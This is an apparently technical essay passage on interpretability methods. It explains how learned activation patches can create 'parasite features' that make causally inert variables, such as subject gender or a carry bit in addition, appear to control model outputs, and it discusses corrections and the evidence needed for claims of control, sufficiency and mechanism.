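A patch can mislead even if it produces a natural activation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. A learned patch can still make gender appear to control whether the model writes "is" or "are".

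Suppose an activation has two entries, gender (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). Suppose also that the method has learned to describe activations by gender and by *gender minus number*. Patching from "the woman" into "the man" copies the woman's gender, 1, and keeps the man's value of gender minus number, 0. The only activation with these values is (1, 1), which is plural, so the model writes "are".

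This is exactly the natural activation for "the women", so any correction that leaves natural activations alone will return it unchanged. The experiment appears to show that gender controls the verb, although by construction gender has no effect on the verb.

In general, a parasite feature combines two directions that are causally unrelated in the network's normal computation. A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by a property, such as the subject's gender. A *steering direction* changes the output in a predictable way, such as from singular to plural verbs. The patch takes the difference between source and target along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by a factor k, and adds the result along the steering direction.

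If the two directions are at right angles, Sutter and colleagues require

(m + τ) / 2d < k < g / w

On the left, m is the largest natural value along the steering direction, τ is the threshold at which the output switches, and 2d is the minimum separation between the two groups of inputs. The left bound makes k large enough for a patch between groups to switch the output. On the right, g is the smallest distance from a natural activation to a threshold, and w is the largest spread within a group along the discriminative direction. The right bound keeps k small enough that patches within a group change nothing. The paper concludes that if such a k exists, an invertible linear map passes the test for every pair of inputs.

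The proof also assumes that the network's output already matches the proposed algorithm's on unedited inputs, since patching an activation into itself has no effect. The gender example does not meet this condition, because the model correctly writes "is" after "the woman". The theorem therefore applies more directly to tasks that the network already performs.

One such task is adding two-digit numbers. A hypothesis from a benchmark for interpretability methods is that models use a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, patching that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, DAS with ordinary rotations could not control the carry reliably, but adding a linear map on just two dimensions made it work. The same change strengthened gender's control over verb number in Pythia-1B.

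The geometry may explain why the extra flexibility helped. A pure rotation can move an activation along the steering direction by at most half the difference along the discriminative direction. In the two-entry example, that moves grammatical number from −1 to 0, which is not enough to make it plural.

Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that the learned carry variable was a parasite feature:

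- The directions that separated the inputs and changed the answer were at right angles. For genuine agreement between subjects and verbs in number, the two could be aligned.
- Removing the learned subspace lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces left it at about 99.1%.
- The same carry information could be made to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy.

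The last result is the most convincing, because carrying a one should never change an answer by 7. The small effect of removing the subspace is weaker evidence, since other parts of the model may have compensated. These results don't rule out a carry variable, because the model may represent one in a way that a linear map cannot find.

### Which misleading effects a correction could remove

Nobody seems to have tested corrections on these two mechanisms, so what follows is inferred from how they work. A correction could plausibly remove much of an effect that depends on a dormant direction, because such a direction usually varies little on ordinary inputs, and the Gaussian calculation suggests that denoising removes most of an edit along a direction like that. The disconnected part may survive, but it doesn't affect the output. The correction could also weaken genuine effects, as projection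 did in the toy network.

Parasite features are harder to remove because natural activations can vary a lot along their steering directions, in which case denoising would preserve most of the edit. Sutter and colleagues note that a patched activation may occur naturally on inputs other than those tested, but they did not measure how often this happens. In the addition task, activations from ordinary sums lay in a part of the learned plane where moving an activation did not change the answer. The patches that changed the answer by 10 had to move activations out of that area, so a correction trained on ordinary sums might undo them.

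A conditional sampler could remove the gender effect by holding number fixed. Given a feminine singular subject, it would return (1, −1), the activation for "the woman", and the verb would stay singular. But the researcher would have to know to hold number fixed, and someone who already suspected a link between gender and number could test for it directly.

### A similar problem in feature visualisation

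Learned priors have caused the same difficulty in feature visualisation, where researchers search for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit in an image classifier. Without constraints, the search often produces unnatural high-frequency patterns. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compared remedies ranging from simple penalties on these patterns to generative models trained on real images. The generative models gave the most realistic pictures, but they made it unclear what came from the classifier and what came from the prior.

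In one example from Olah and colleagues, the photographs that most activated a unit showed baseballs, but the optimised image suggested that the unit responded to stripes. A strong prior trained on photographs might hide this by turning the stripes back into a baseball, because that is where such stripes usually occur. Olah and colleagues also noted that with a strong enough prior, optimising an image becomes similar to searching the dataset. Ideal conditional resampling likewise becomes similar to running ordinary prompts. It therefore makes sense to publish the uncorrected result of an edit next to the corrected one. The two may differ because the correction removed an artefact or because it added something typical, and readers who see only the corrected result cannot tell that there was a difference.

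### What different claims require

For *control*, the edit and the correction together form the method. They have to produce the intended outputs on new prompts without unacceptable side effects, but δ doesn't have to survive the correction and the activation doesn't have to be natural. Running the correction without an edit is still useful, because this zero-dose drift may cause most of the change in outputs.

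An activation is *sufficient* for a behaviour if putting it in a particular place is enough to produce that behaviour. A corrected edit can support a claim of sufficiency about P(h + δ). To attribute the behaviour to δ, the researcher also has to subtract the effect of P(h) and show that the correction did not change other variables that matter. Even then, the claim is only about what the network can do, and parasite features also pass tests of sufficiency.

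To claim that a variable is part of a network's *mechanism* is to claim that the network uses it on ordinary inputs. This claim needs evidence that removing the variable weakens the behaviour, and that the components between the edit and the output respond as they do without an edit. The search method should also not find variables that the network could not sensibly be using, such as a carry that adds 7.

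*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes two edits for testing whether a model's explanation of its own answer uses information about a cue in the prompt. If v is a direction of length 1 that distinguishes two cues, the edits are

- Erase: h becomes h − (h · v)v
- Replace: h becomes h + (h′ · v − h · v)v

where h′ is the activation on the same question with the other cue. Neither edit has an adjustable strength. Erasing removes only what was there, and replacing inserts only a value the network produced by itself. The combination with the rest of h can still be unnatural, so a correction may have a role, but it has much less to repair than after strong steering. The two edits also test different things. The carry feature in Llama passed a test much like replacement, but erasing it hardly affected addition.
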